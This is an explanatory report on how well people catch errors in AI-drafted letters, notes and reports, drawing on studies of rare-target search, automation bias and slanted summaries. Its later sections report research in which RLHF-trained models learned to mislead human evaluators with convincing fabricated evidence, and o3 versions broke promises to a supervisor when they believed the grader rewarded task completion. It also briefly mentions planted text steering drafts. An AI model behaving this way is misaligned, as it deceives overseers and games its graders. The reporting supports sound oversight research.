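In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff doubted that people had failed to see the targets. They had 20 young adults look for tools among toys, clothes and other objects. Half the participants could not change an answer. They missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. The other participants could press a key to correct their previous answer. They missed 4% and 10%, a difference that could be due to chance. In many of the misses, people noticed the tool but had already pressed the wrong key.

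The errors of the group that couldn't make corrections look like a pure shift in criterion. Calculated from their average error rates, sensitivity is about 3.7 at both prevalences, while the criterion rises from 0.6 to 1.4. But signal detection theory only describes the pattern of errors, which can have several causes, and many of these people knew that they had seen a tool.

Slips should matter less in slower work. Fleck and Mitroff's participants averaged less than three seconds per picture, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. The caseworker spends even longer, at 2.1 minutes per letter. If slips fully explained the effect, radiologists should not show it.

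Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this at a hospital by slipping 100 old cases, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising a test case. They missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session, where the prevalence was 50%, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

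The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, these rates mean sensitivity was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 compared with 1.8 in the session, so a stricter criterion may not be the only cause. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, likewise calls a stricter criterion an important part of the effect but "not the whole story".

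The session also differed from the clinic in more than prevalence, because the six radiologists knew it was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. But people may also try harder when they know someone will mark their answers.

### What feedback does

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared searches in which targets appeared 30% of the time or less with searches in which they appeared around 50% of the time. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was higher by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change reliably.

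The shift was larger by about one standard deviation, with a wide margin of error, in experiments that told participants after every picture whether they had answered correctly. A larger shift makes sense there, because almost all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shifted the other way and began to count doubtful items as targets when clear ones became scarce.

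Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in many workplaces. Caseworkers seldom learn whether a letter they approved was sound, so the effect may be weaker in a benefits office. The published studies may also exaggerate it. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results, and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

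However, people can learn in other ways that targets are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) re-analysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. The students received no feedback during the main task, but the researchers told them in advance what share of the cells was cancerous. When that share was 10%, the students missed 51% of the cancerous cells. A supplier's announcement that its AI is right 99% of the time might affect a caseworker in the same way.

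Taking a majority vote among seven students didn't help either. If each person has a 49% chance of catching a target, a majority vote of three people will catch it 48.5% of the time, and larger groups will catch it even less often. Letting a single objection stop a draft would avoid this problem, but any one person's false alarm would then stop a draft too.

Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, shifted the criterion on purpose. They falsely told untrained people searching mammograms that they were missing about 40% of the cancers, when most people missed 20%. These participants went on to miss fewer cancers than people who received no feedback, but they also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed the same. In another experiment, signing a pledge to do their best reduced the number of targets participants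 missed when searching for letters of the alphabet but not when searching mammograms, so asking reviewers for a signature may not make them more attentive. Stressing the medical importance of the task did help. Other researchers have tried adding known targets to the search, as in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

People also seem more likely to miss a kind of target that rarely appears. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* draws on millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game. Players found 27% of the illegal items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time and 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Similarly, a caseworker who corrects wrong dates every week might still overlook an invented reason that appears once in a thousand letters.

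### From pictures to text

Checking a letter differs from searching a picture for a tool. The searcher knows what tools look like and can see the whole picture, but a fault in a letter can take almost any form, and the evidence for it may be in a file the caseworker has not opened.

Checking a letter against its source is perhaps more like comparing fingerprints. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, participants missed 13% of targets when most cases were targets and 29% when half were. The trainees missed about as many as novices did.

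Two studies of email come closer to office work. In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), people handled 300 messages in a simulated clerical job, where 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of messages. But at that rate each person faced only three attacks, and the participants were only 33 students, according to the security company Kaspersky.

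Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, asked people to sort emails into legitimate and not legitimate. Rarity had a different effect here. When phishing emails (messages that try to trick the reader) were rare, participants became less able to tell them from legitimate ones. If that holds for drafts, telling reviewers to object more readily would not be enough to restore their catch rate. However, participants did little better than chance in all three experiments, so their performance had little room to fall.

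These emails were attacks, not faulty drafts, and the participants did not have to approve anything. In the studies that did use AI output, Yu and colleagues did not know which code was faulty, and Dissanayake and colleagues did not vary how often defects appeared. Applying the low-prevalence effect to AI-written prose is therefore still an analogy. Reviewers may also miss errors that are not rare. Four of Dissanayake and colleagues' six tasks contained a defect, and participants still missed most of the silent ones.

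### When the drafts get better

Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox": as software filters out more cyberattacks, people become more likely to fall for the ones that remain. The same reasoning suggests that as AI drafts become more accurate, reviewers will be more likely to miss each remaining error.

A higher miss rate doesn't mean more faults will get out. In the 2005 experiment, the miss rate rose about fourfold, from 7% to 30%, but targets became 50 times rarer. If the targets had been faulty letters, the share of letters sent out with a fault would have fallen from 3.5% to 0.3%. That share rises only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than prevalence shrinks. In Lijo's model the two factors are equal, so the share stays the same. In the experiments on pictures, the miss rate grew by a smaller factor than prevalence shrank.

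Prevalence also limits how many faults a poor reviewer can let through. If it drops to 1%, the residual fault rate cannot exceed 1%, even if the caseworker stops reading altogether. In the earlier example of 100 letters, the residual rate was 4%.

The paradox is a bigger problem for an office that assumes its catch rate is fixed. Suppose it measures a catch rate of 80% when 10% of letters are faulty, then buys a better system that cuts the share of faulty letters to 1%. It will expect 0.2% of letters to go out with faults. If the catch rate has meanwhile fallen to 50%, the true figure is 0.5%, two and a half times as high.

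The catch rate could also fall for other reasons. A better system may remove the obvious faults first, such as an impossible date, and leave those that a caseworker can find only by checking the case notes. The caseworker would then catch a smaller share of the faults while being just as attentive. Longer runs of sound letters may also encourage habituation. Faulty letters come about ten apart on average at a prevalence of 10%, and about a hundred apart at 1%.

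The evidence that people are more likely to miss targets when they are rare is strong for pictures, thin for emails and indirect for AI drafts. We don't know how large the effect would be in a benefits office. Researchers could measure it by giving caseworkers the same faulty letters in queues with different error rates, but this would be slow. If 1% of letters were faulty, a caseworker reading 200 a day would need ten days to see 20 faulty ones.

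## How often domain staff catch a wrong draft

The few tests with real staff have produced mixed results, some of them discouraging. Someone who knows the subject of a draft ought to do better than most of the people in the experiments so far, who were searching unfamiliar pictures or sorting emails. A caseworker who has explained the appeal rules a hundred times, for example, has a good chance of noticing when a letter gets them wrong. But people tend to assume that human oversight works instead of testing it, as one researcher complains in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026).

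### Caseworkers and a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers, with about four years' experience on average, from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for food benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The researchers modelled the questions on mistakes that government offices make, and two experts in auditing benefit cases confirmed the correct answers.

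The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to see only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggested answer that seemed to come from a chatbot. The researchers had actually prepared the suggestions in advance to control how many were wrong. The share of correct suggestions ranged from 53% to 100%, depending on the caseworker.

The caseworkers without suggestions answered 49% of the questions correctly. The questions were meant to be difficult, and they would have scored only 20% to 25% by guessing. Suggestions that were 53% to 73% accurate raised the average score to 57%, and suggestions that were 96% to 100% accurate raised it to 76%.

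So even a poor chatbot was better than none, on average. To see how wrong suggestions affected caseworkers' answers, the researchers looked at 35 questions on which some caseworkers had received one. They rated each question's difficulty by how well the unaided group had answered it.

| Share of answers that were correct | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 75% | 54% | 22% |
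| Correct suggestion | 85% | 79% | 68% |
| Wrong suggestion | 30% | 22% | 13% |

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy from 75% to 30%, a drop of three fifths, which the paper rounds up to two thirds. Lucky guesses can account for only about 7 of the 75 percentage points, so most of the caseworkers who went wrong would probably have known the answer without the suggestion.

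Only four of the questions were easy, so the 30% is a rough figure. But accuracy on the 11 medium questions fell by about the same proportion, and on the 20 hard ones, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion did worse than if they had guessed.

The last row of the table is close to a catch rate, but it counts a caseworker who rejected the wrong suggestion and then chose another wrong answer as having missed the error. In an office, that caseworker's doubts might have prompted them to look up the rule, which the researchers had asked them not to do. Caseworkers typically spent 37 seconds on a question with a suggestion and 38 seconds on one without, so the experiment measured what people catch quickly and from memory. The caseworker with 200 letters a day is under similar pressure, with 2.1 minutes for each letter and only 50 seconds of that left after reading it.

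More than a third of the participants failed a test of whether they had read the instructions carefully. The researchers kept them in the main analysis because caseworkers are often distracted at work too. The results were similar without them.

### When reviewers reject good advice

The caseworkers also rejected many correct suggestions. Anyone who copied the best chatbots would have scored at least 96%, but caseworkers who saw their suggestions averaged 76%. Once the chatbot was more than about 80% accurate, further improvements did little to raise the caseworkers' scores. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau".

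This matters for review because a reviewer can make a sound draft worse. The earlier formula for the residual fault rate ignores that possibility. If the spoil rate is the share of sound drafts into which the reviewer introduces a fault, the full formula is

residual fault rate = prevalence × (1 − catch rate) + (1 − prevalence) × spoil rate

For the easy questions, the catch rate was 30% and the spoil rate was 15%. Suppose a chatbot answers 10% of such questions wrongly. After review, 7% of the answers are wrong because the caseworker missed the chatbot's mistake, and another 13% are wrong because the caseworker overruled a correct answer. The total is 20%, twice the rate without review. Review would reduce the number of wrong answers only if the chatbot was wrong on more than a third of the easy questions.

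A quiz does not show that offices should stop reviewing drafts, because someone taking a quiz who distrusts a suggestion has to pick another answer on the spot, while a caseworker reviewing a letter can check the rulebook. Still, an office should not assume that every change a reviewer makes is an improvement.

The caseworkers seem to have made both mistakes because they could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. When the researchers asked them how accurate the chatbot had been, their estimates had almost no relationship to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and they agreed with inaccurate chatbots about as often as with accurate ones. Even after 45 suggestions, they could not judge how common errors were, which reviewers in Lijo's model need to know to decide how long to check. Years of experience made little difference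 to their scores.

### Police supervisors

The caseworkers were answering questions about rules that many of them seldom used, whereas police supervisors who approve reports are doing more familiar work. Adams and colleagues (2026) recruited 92 such supervisors, all sergeants or above, who had been approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. The supervisors rated 80 reports from a randomised trial without knowing which ones officers had written with AI. According to the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation that opposes such tools, officers had used Axon's Draft One for 20 of the 80.

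The supervisors did no better than chance at guessing which reports involved AI. They gave the two kinds similar ratings overall but rated the AI-assisted ones lower on accuracy, by enough to move an average report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Yet they approved both kinds equally often, about 22% of the time, which matches earlier estimates of how often real reports are approved on the first attempt.

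These supervisors approved only 22% of reports, so they were not approving them automatically. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, as one would expect from software that does not process the video, but approved them at the same rate as the others.

The ACLU takes the lower ratings as a sign that experienced managers are not fooled by AI's polished style. Adams and colleagues argue instead that supervisors' idea of quality doesn't cover the problems AI brings, and that it doesn't matter much whether supervisors can recognise AI writing, since that is not their job. The AI-assisted reports used longer words and were harder to read, but the supervisors' ratings did not reflect this. In RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Adams, a former police officer, says that officers get into trouble under cross-examination over wrong or missing facts,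 and that Adams has not seen it happen over punctuation. But well-constructed paragraphs make it easy to think that a report is good.

The evidence that AI-assisted reports seemed less accurate is fairly weak. The result just passes the usual statistical threshold (p = 0.038), and accuracy was one of six qualities the supervisors rated. If AI made no difference and the six ratings were independent, at least one would still pass about a quarter of the time. All six ratings were lower for AI-assisted reports, but a supervisor who dislikes a report probably marks it down on everything.

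The approval rates are also imprecise. The supervisors made 354 ratings, or about four each. If a quarter of those were for AI-assisted reports, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points in approvals. The accuracy ratings are impressions, not counts of errors, so they do not provide a catch rate.

Users can badly misjudge these tools. In an earlier randomised trial, Adams's team found that Draft One saved officers no time, but about half of those who used it believed it had.

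### A wrong mark with the answers in plain sight

Reviewers may miss an error because it is hard to find. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, removed that difficulty. They showed 1,339 working teachers in Greece a pupil's exercise in their own subject, with a list stating which of its five answers were correct. Half the teachers read that a colleague had already given the exercise 5 out of 10, and half read that an AI system had.

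The mark was always 5, which was wrong in both versions. The exercise deserved 8 in the harsh version, where four of the five answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off.

| | Fair mark | Average distance from it, "colleague" label | Average distance from it, "AI" label |
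|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh version | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Lenient version | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. The raw difference was 0.2 points, and the estimate after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and background was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, whether they thought it came from an AI made no significant difference.

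Teachers left much of the error in place whichever label they saw. Even when the harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's and the correct answers were on the screen, their final marks were 1.4 points from the fair mark on average. The researchers estimated that the AI label added only 0.3 points. Without the colleague label for comparison, they might have attributed the whole gap to automation bias, although more than four fifths of it would have been there anyway.

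Some of the gap may not be error, because some teachers may have departed from the answer key deliberately. In their comments, teachers said grading should take account of illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances. But these reasons would apply equally under both labels, so they do not explain why the label mattered.

Goulas and colleagues think that a harsh mark makes an AI seem competent, so teachers defer to it. But they asked teachers what they thought of the grader only after the marking, and in both versions teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague. Those ratings are hard to reconcile with this explanation.

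The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Among older teachers and those less confident with technology, the effect was small and could have been due to chance. The differences between some of these groups are uncertain, but the results don't support choosing an office's most tech-savvy staff as reviewers.

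Each teacher marked a single exercise in a survey, and no pupil's grade depended on the result. Nobody seems to have tested whether the pattern carries over to benefits letters. If it did, reviewers would be more likely to approve a wrongly strict letter, such as the one cutting Ms Hart's housing payment, when an AI had written it than when a colleague had.

### Which errors people notice

The kind of error may matter as much as who is checking. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people through a paid online task site, with no particular knowledge of the subject, greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure they had planted.

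Participants caught 82% of the errors with muddled digits and about 77% of those that used a real figure from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke a rule about which emissions to count, even though every screen showed a summary of the rules. Not understanding the rules also led people to reject a correct figure in one table. It looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a particular distinction, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

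A careful reader can find the first two kinds of error by comparing the figure with its source. Finding the third requires some understanding of the subject, so specialists should have the greatest advantage there. The experiment included no specialists, so it did not measure that advantage.

Beck and colleagues also had half the participants enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This group accepted more of the wrong figures, which the researchers see as a loss of engagement. But it also rejected fewer correct figures, and its overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The extra work seems to have made participants need stronger evidence before rejecting a figure (a higher criterion, in signal detection theory). Caseworkers are usually in the same position, since whoever finds a fault in a letter has to fix it. An office that worries more about missed faults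 than about false alarms could let reviewers send a draft back without fixing it.

Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference. It also made no difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. The second result counts against the weak evidence from *Looks Fine to Me* that a single good draft can make reviewers less careful.

Of the participants, 1,230 had answered a survey about their attitude to AI a week earlier. Those with a less favourable view of AI accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The study doesn't show whether telling reviewers to be sceptical would help, because it measured attitudes without changing them. The sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as being more careful in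 general.

### What clinicians change in AI-written notes

Clinicians who use AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a draft note, provide some evidence from ordinary work. They attended the consultation and know the medicine, and the software can record every change they make to the draft.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot of an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. The 31 volunteer physicians used the scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts for errors. They found that 18% of these drafts left out something important enough to include, 11.5% contained something that nobody had said, and 9.3% included inaccurate or misattributed material from the conversation. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, and another incorrectly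 recorded that the patient had diabetes.

In 19 of the 356 drafts, or 5.3%, the physician judged that an error could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. If those drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts had such an error. The pilot did not measure how many errors remained in the signed notes, but if physicians caught, for illustration, 90% of these, they would still have signed about 40 drafts with a serious error. The 5.3% may be too low, since it includes only the errors that physicians noticed when asked to look.

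In the 960 notes with editing data, the typical physician changed 9% of the words, and 15% of the notes went through unchanged. About two thirds of the assessed drafts had no errors worth mentioning, so light editing doesn't prove that the physicians were careless. But individual physicians' averages ranged from 2% to 69% of words changed. Specialty explains some of this variation, since ear, nose and throat doctors edited much more than family doctors. Personal habit probably explains much of the rest.

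*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes edited by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. The same comparison would be difficult for police reports because, as EFF points out, a draft from Axon's tool disappears when the officer closes the window.

Clinicians mostly changed the medical content. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses, with some passages in more than one category. A typical correction would change the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg. Clinicians changed how certain the note sounded in only 4% of the passages, for example by replacing "due to" with "likely due to".

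Encouragingly, this means clinicians do more than tidy the grammar. But edits show only what clinicians noticed, and Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct. Clinicians may have seldom changed the level of certainty because it was usually right, or because they seldom noticed when it was wrong.

*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians edited the assessment and plan section most heavily, and that some used the AI only for sections they considered reliable. Such selective use means the text they review has a lower rate of faults, which may be easier to achieve than catching a larger share of the faults.

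The strongest evidence that review works comes from speech recognition, an older kind of software that only turns speech into text. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition tends to produce garbled words, which are easier to spot than a fluent sentence about something that never happened. The paper adds that omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. Clinicians in simulations also needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note, more than twice as long as our caseworker has for a letter.

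### What subject knowledge protects against

Experts are good at noticing things that make no sense in their field. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* gives examples from a clinic that used an AI scribe and kept its notes in Dutch. The scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care), and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. It also inserted advice to "continue chemotherapy" for a heart patient who had mentioned having had cancer. Any reader would question the plant care, but a typist might have left in the chemotherapy advice, because recognizing that a cardiologist would not normally give it takes some medical knowledge.

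Knowledge helps less when a wrong statement is plausible and the expert would have to contradict it. Most of the Los Angeles caseworkers could have answered the easy questions correctly on their own, but wrong drafts reduced their correct answers by about the same proportion on easy questions as on medium ones. To overrule a draft, a reviewer has to recall the rule, notice the conflict and trust their own memory over the text.

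Staff also cannot tell from subject knowledge that the source is wrong. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two AI scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into its note and the other carried 12. Ten of the 20 were mistakes in translating what the patient said, and the scribes carried over eight and ten of these, respectively. A clinician who doesn't speak the patient's language would hear the same mistranslation that the scribe recorded, so the note would match what they remember, and only someone who understood both languages could catch the error.

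Professional training also doesn't necessarily help people judge an AI's performance over many cases. DHInsights, a trade publication, reports an experiment in which doctors judged a treatment's effectiveness after a classification had labelled patients by their sensitivity to it. In one version, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, but the doctors still judged it moderately effective, much as lay people had in an earlier study. Judging it correctly required keeping track of recovery rates, and medical knowledge apparently helped little with that. A caseworker would have similar difficulty noticing that letters to women and men gave different advice.

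An expert's memory of a particular case is a separate protection, and AI drafts may weaken it. Adams argues in RTI International's podcast that writing is a way of thinking, and that a sergeant will remember a report they wrote much better than one they only read. Officers who review drafts instead of writing reports may therefore remember less when they testify a year later. Adams suggests that they start with their own notes or dictation, have the AI organize these, and then review every sentence. That record would also give them something to compare the draft with.

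### How strong is automation bias among experts?

Some research suggests that experts have the opposite problem and rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists an AI's predictions about the cases they were diagnosing. On average this did not improve their performance, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own judgement as independent evidence, even though both were readings of the same scan. Giving them more background information about the patient did help.

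*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews 37 studies of people using AI to interpret data. The studies' findings conflict on whether experts show automation bias, even when the AI works in the same way and gives the expert a single recommendation to accept or reject. Ziadeh and Knoche blame vague task descriptions and too little testing with the systems' intended users. They want researchers to report how much participants know about the subject, AI and data analysis, since "expert" can mean an expert in any of these.

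An experiment on fact-checking suggests how both sides could be right. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people gave too little weight to an AI's predictions, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement. But they also made less effort when the AI seemed confident. People may therefore stick to an opinion they have already formed, yet readily rely on the AI to avoid having to form one.

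Whether experts catch a wrong draft may depend heavily on whether they reach a view before seeing the AI's. A radiologist can first form an opinion from the scan, but a caseworker who opens a finished letter begins with the AI's version and may never work out what they would have written. Studies of radiologists may therefore underestimate automation bias in people who review drafts. This is an inference from different experiments. A proper test would have the same staff review the same drafts, with half of them noting the main facts first.

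Adding explanations can make people more likely to accept whatever the AI proposes. In an experiment with 257 medical students, *AI Transparency Paradox* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues) found that explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 when it was wrong.

### Better on average

Automation bias can also do harm in an office where AI improves the average result. In the Los Angeles experiment, a correct chatbot suggestion raised caseworkers' accuracy on hard questions by 45 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by 9. By a rough calculation, the chatbot would improve their accuracy on these questions if it was right more than 17% of the time. On easy questions, a correct suggestion added only 10 points and a wrong one took away 45, so the chatbot had to be right more than 81% of the time to help.

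The experiment was inspired by a real chatbot that a company called Nava built for caseworkers in the city. The chatbot answered 85% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% when it had to write out its answers. If it were 76% accurate on both easy and hard questions, which is probably too pessimistic for the easy ones, caseworkers' accuracy would rise by 32 points on hard questions and fall by 3 on easy ones. An office that tracked only the average would see a large improvement, even though clients with easy questions got slightly worse answers.

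## Drafts that mislead without a plain error

The caseworkers, teachers and clinicians in those studies mostly looked for false statements. A draft can also mislead when every statement in it is true, and checking the statements one by one does not catch the problem.

### One case, two summaries

Suppose Ms Hart appeals against the cut to her housing payment, and the software drafts a summary of her case for the officer deciding the appeal. The table shows five facts from her case notes, invented for this example, and two ways to summarise each.

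| Case notes | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| She reported her new job nine days after it began. The limit is 14 days. | She reported her new job within the time limit. | She did not report her new job until nine days after it began. |
| She missed a call from the office and rang back the next morning. | She returned a missed call the next morning. | She missed a call from the office. |
| The office has no payslips. Nobody has asked her for any. | The office has not asked her for payslips. | She has provided no payslips. |
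| She said she works 12 hours a week. Her employer confirmed it. | She works 12 hours a week. | She claims to work 12 hours a week. |
| She is a month behind on her rent. She had never been behind before the cut. | She fell behind on her rent after the cut. | She is in rent arrears. |

Every sentence in both summaries is true, but an officer who read only summary B would probably think the claimant was evasive. Summary A describes a claimant who followed the rules until the office cut her money.

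In the first row, the drafts differ in emphasis: A mentions the time limit and B mentions the delay. In the second, B omits that Ms Hart rang back. In the fourth, B makes a confirmed fact sound uncertain by leaving out the employer, and the word "claims" hints at disbelief.

The third row is the hardest to catch. A caseworker who opened the notes would have caught the false "declined to provide" in Ms Hart's original letter, but "She has provided no payslips" passes the same check. It misleads because readers take the mention of missing payslips to mean that somebody had asked for them.

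Software that links each sentence to the case notes would not help much here, because every sentence in summary B has a line to link to. To find an omission, the caseworker has to read the whole file and decide whether the summary needs each line. Reviewers who notice a gap may still approve the draft. Police supervisors rated AI-assisted reports as less complete but approved them as often as other reports.

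Every summary leaves something out, and summary A isn't neutral either, because it omits the nine days. A slant can reasonably be called a fault if an officer who read only the summary would decide differently from one who read the whole file.

A draft can also misjudge how urgent something is without looking odd. In *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, Satheakeerthy, Jesudason and colleagues (2025) had an AI model suggest treatment plans for 20 eye patients and rated six of the plans unsafe. In one case the doctor wanted to see the patient again in two weeks but the AI suggested four to six, and either interval would look normal in a note. The researchers also worry about subtler cases, such as a six-month review for a glaucoma patient who should come back in three months because they don't reliably follow treatment.

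### Where slant comes from

The sentence about the payslips reads the same whatever caused it, but the remedy depends on the cause.

Some slant is accidental, because a model has to drop something to shorten a text, and what it drops can change the tone. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on summarising product reviews and media interviews. The summary differed in tone from the original in 26% of cases, and in 10% it favoured the earlier parts of the source. Case notes often run in date order, so a model with this bias might describe Ms Hart's original problem in more detail than how she resolved it.

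An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gives the example of a customer who praised a tablet's apps, speed and light weight but was returning it because it had too little storage. The AI summary kept all the main complaints but dropped the praise for the tablet's speed and weight and the remark that the customer still enjoyed it most of the time. A second AI model, used to classify tone, rated the review neutral and the summary negative.

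Yet the customer was disappointed and sending the tablet back, so the negative summary arguably conveys the verdict better than a balanced one would. The 26% therefore counts all changes in tone, including some that may not be faults. The models were also mostly small, and all are now old. Still, telling one of them to be an unbiased summariser made almost no difference to its rate of tone changes, which went from 14.5% to 15.2% for product reviews and from 21.9% to 21.0% for interviews.

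Slant can also come from how a model is trained. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers and then train it to produce answers that would get high ratings, so the errors that remain may be mainly those that raters find hard to see.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on small models that are long out of date. One model answered questions about passages of roughly 3,800 words and gave arguments for its answers. The researchers paid 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge whether the answers were right. They had three minutes per question, enough to read about a fifth of the passage at average speed. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a computer program worked. The table shows how often the evaluators caught the errors on questions and problems that the model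 got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and what the training rewarded | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewarding answers that people judging similar answers would accept | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, rewarding answers that chatbot users would prefer | 53% | 30% |
| Programs, rewarding those that pass the simple tests people tend to write | 70% | 52% |

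The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their work more often. The evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the training, so they had not become lazier. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. It also picked quotations that supported a wrong answer. An evaluator who looks up such a quotation will find it in the passage, just as a caseworker who checks will find that the office has no payslips.

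When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the remaining wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from what the training rewards. It could recur in an office if the supplier trained the drafting software to produce letters that caseworkers approve unchanged, because a letter with well-hidden faults would count as a success.

In a newer study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training also makes a model's behaviour depend on what its grader (the automated process that scores its output) rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy further on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while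 OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained the other on invented documents stating the reverse.

The researchers then gave both copies a task that required a certain tool and made them promise a supervisor not to use it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often the copies broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
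|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, whether the model did what it had said it would do depended mostly on how the documents described the grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that if the grader is imperfect, such a model can pursue what looks correct over what is correct. During training, it may be impossible to distinguish this model from one that does what its developers intend, because both get high scores.

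The experiments used coding and honesty tests, not case summaries, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Companies also give models safety training before release. If the result carried over to summaries, they would probably be good in the respects a grader checks and less reliable in others, such as whether they mention that Ms Hart rang back.

Slant can also be deliberate. Someone can plant text in a source document to steer the draft, and the reviewer may never see that text, so technical controls must handle this.

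### What slanted text does to readers

Slanted summaries can change what people decide, at least when the slant is strong. Alessa's team showed 70 people either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60%, although the announcement describes it as 32% more likely.

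Nobody in the experiment spent any money. The researchers also deliberately picked summaries with extreme changes in tone, so the results don't show how much effect an average summary has. Typical summaries might even reduce sales, since the most common change in product reviews in the earlier version of the study was from positive to neutral.

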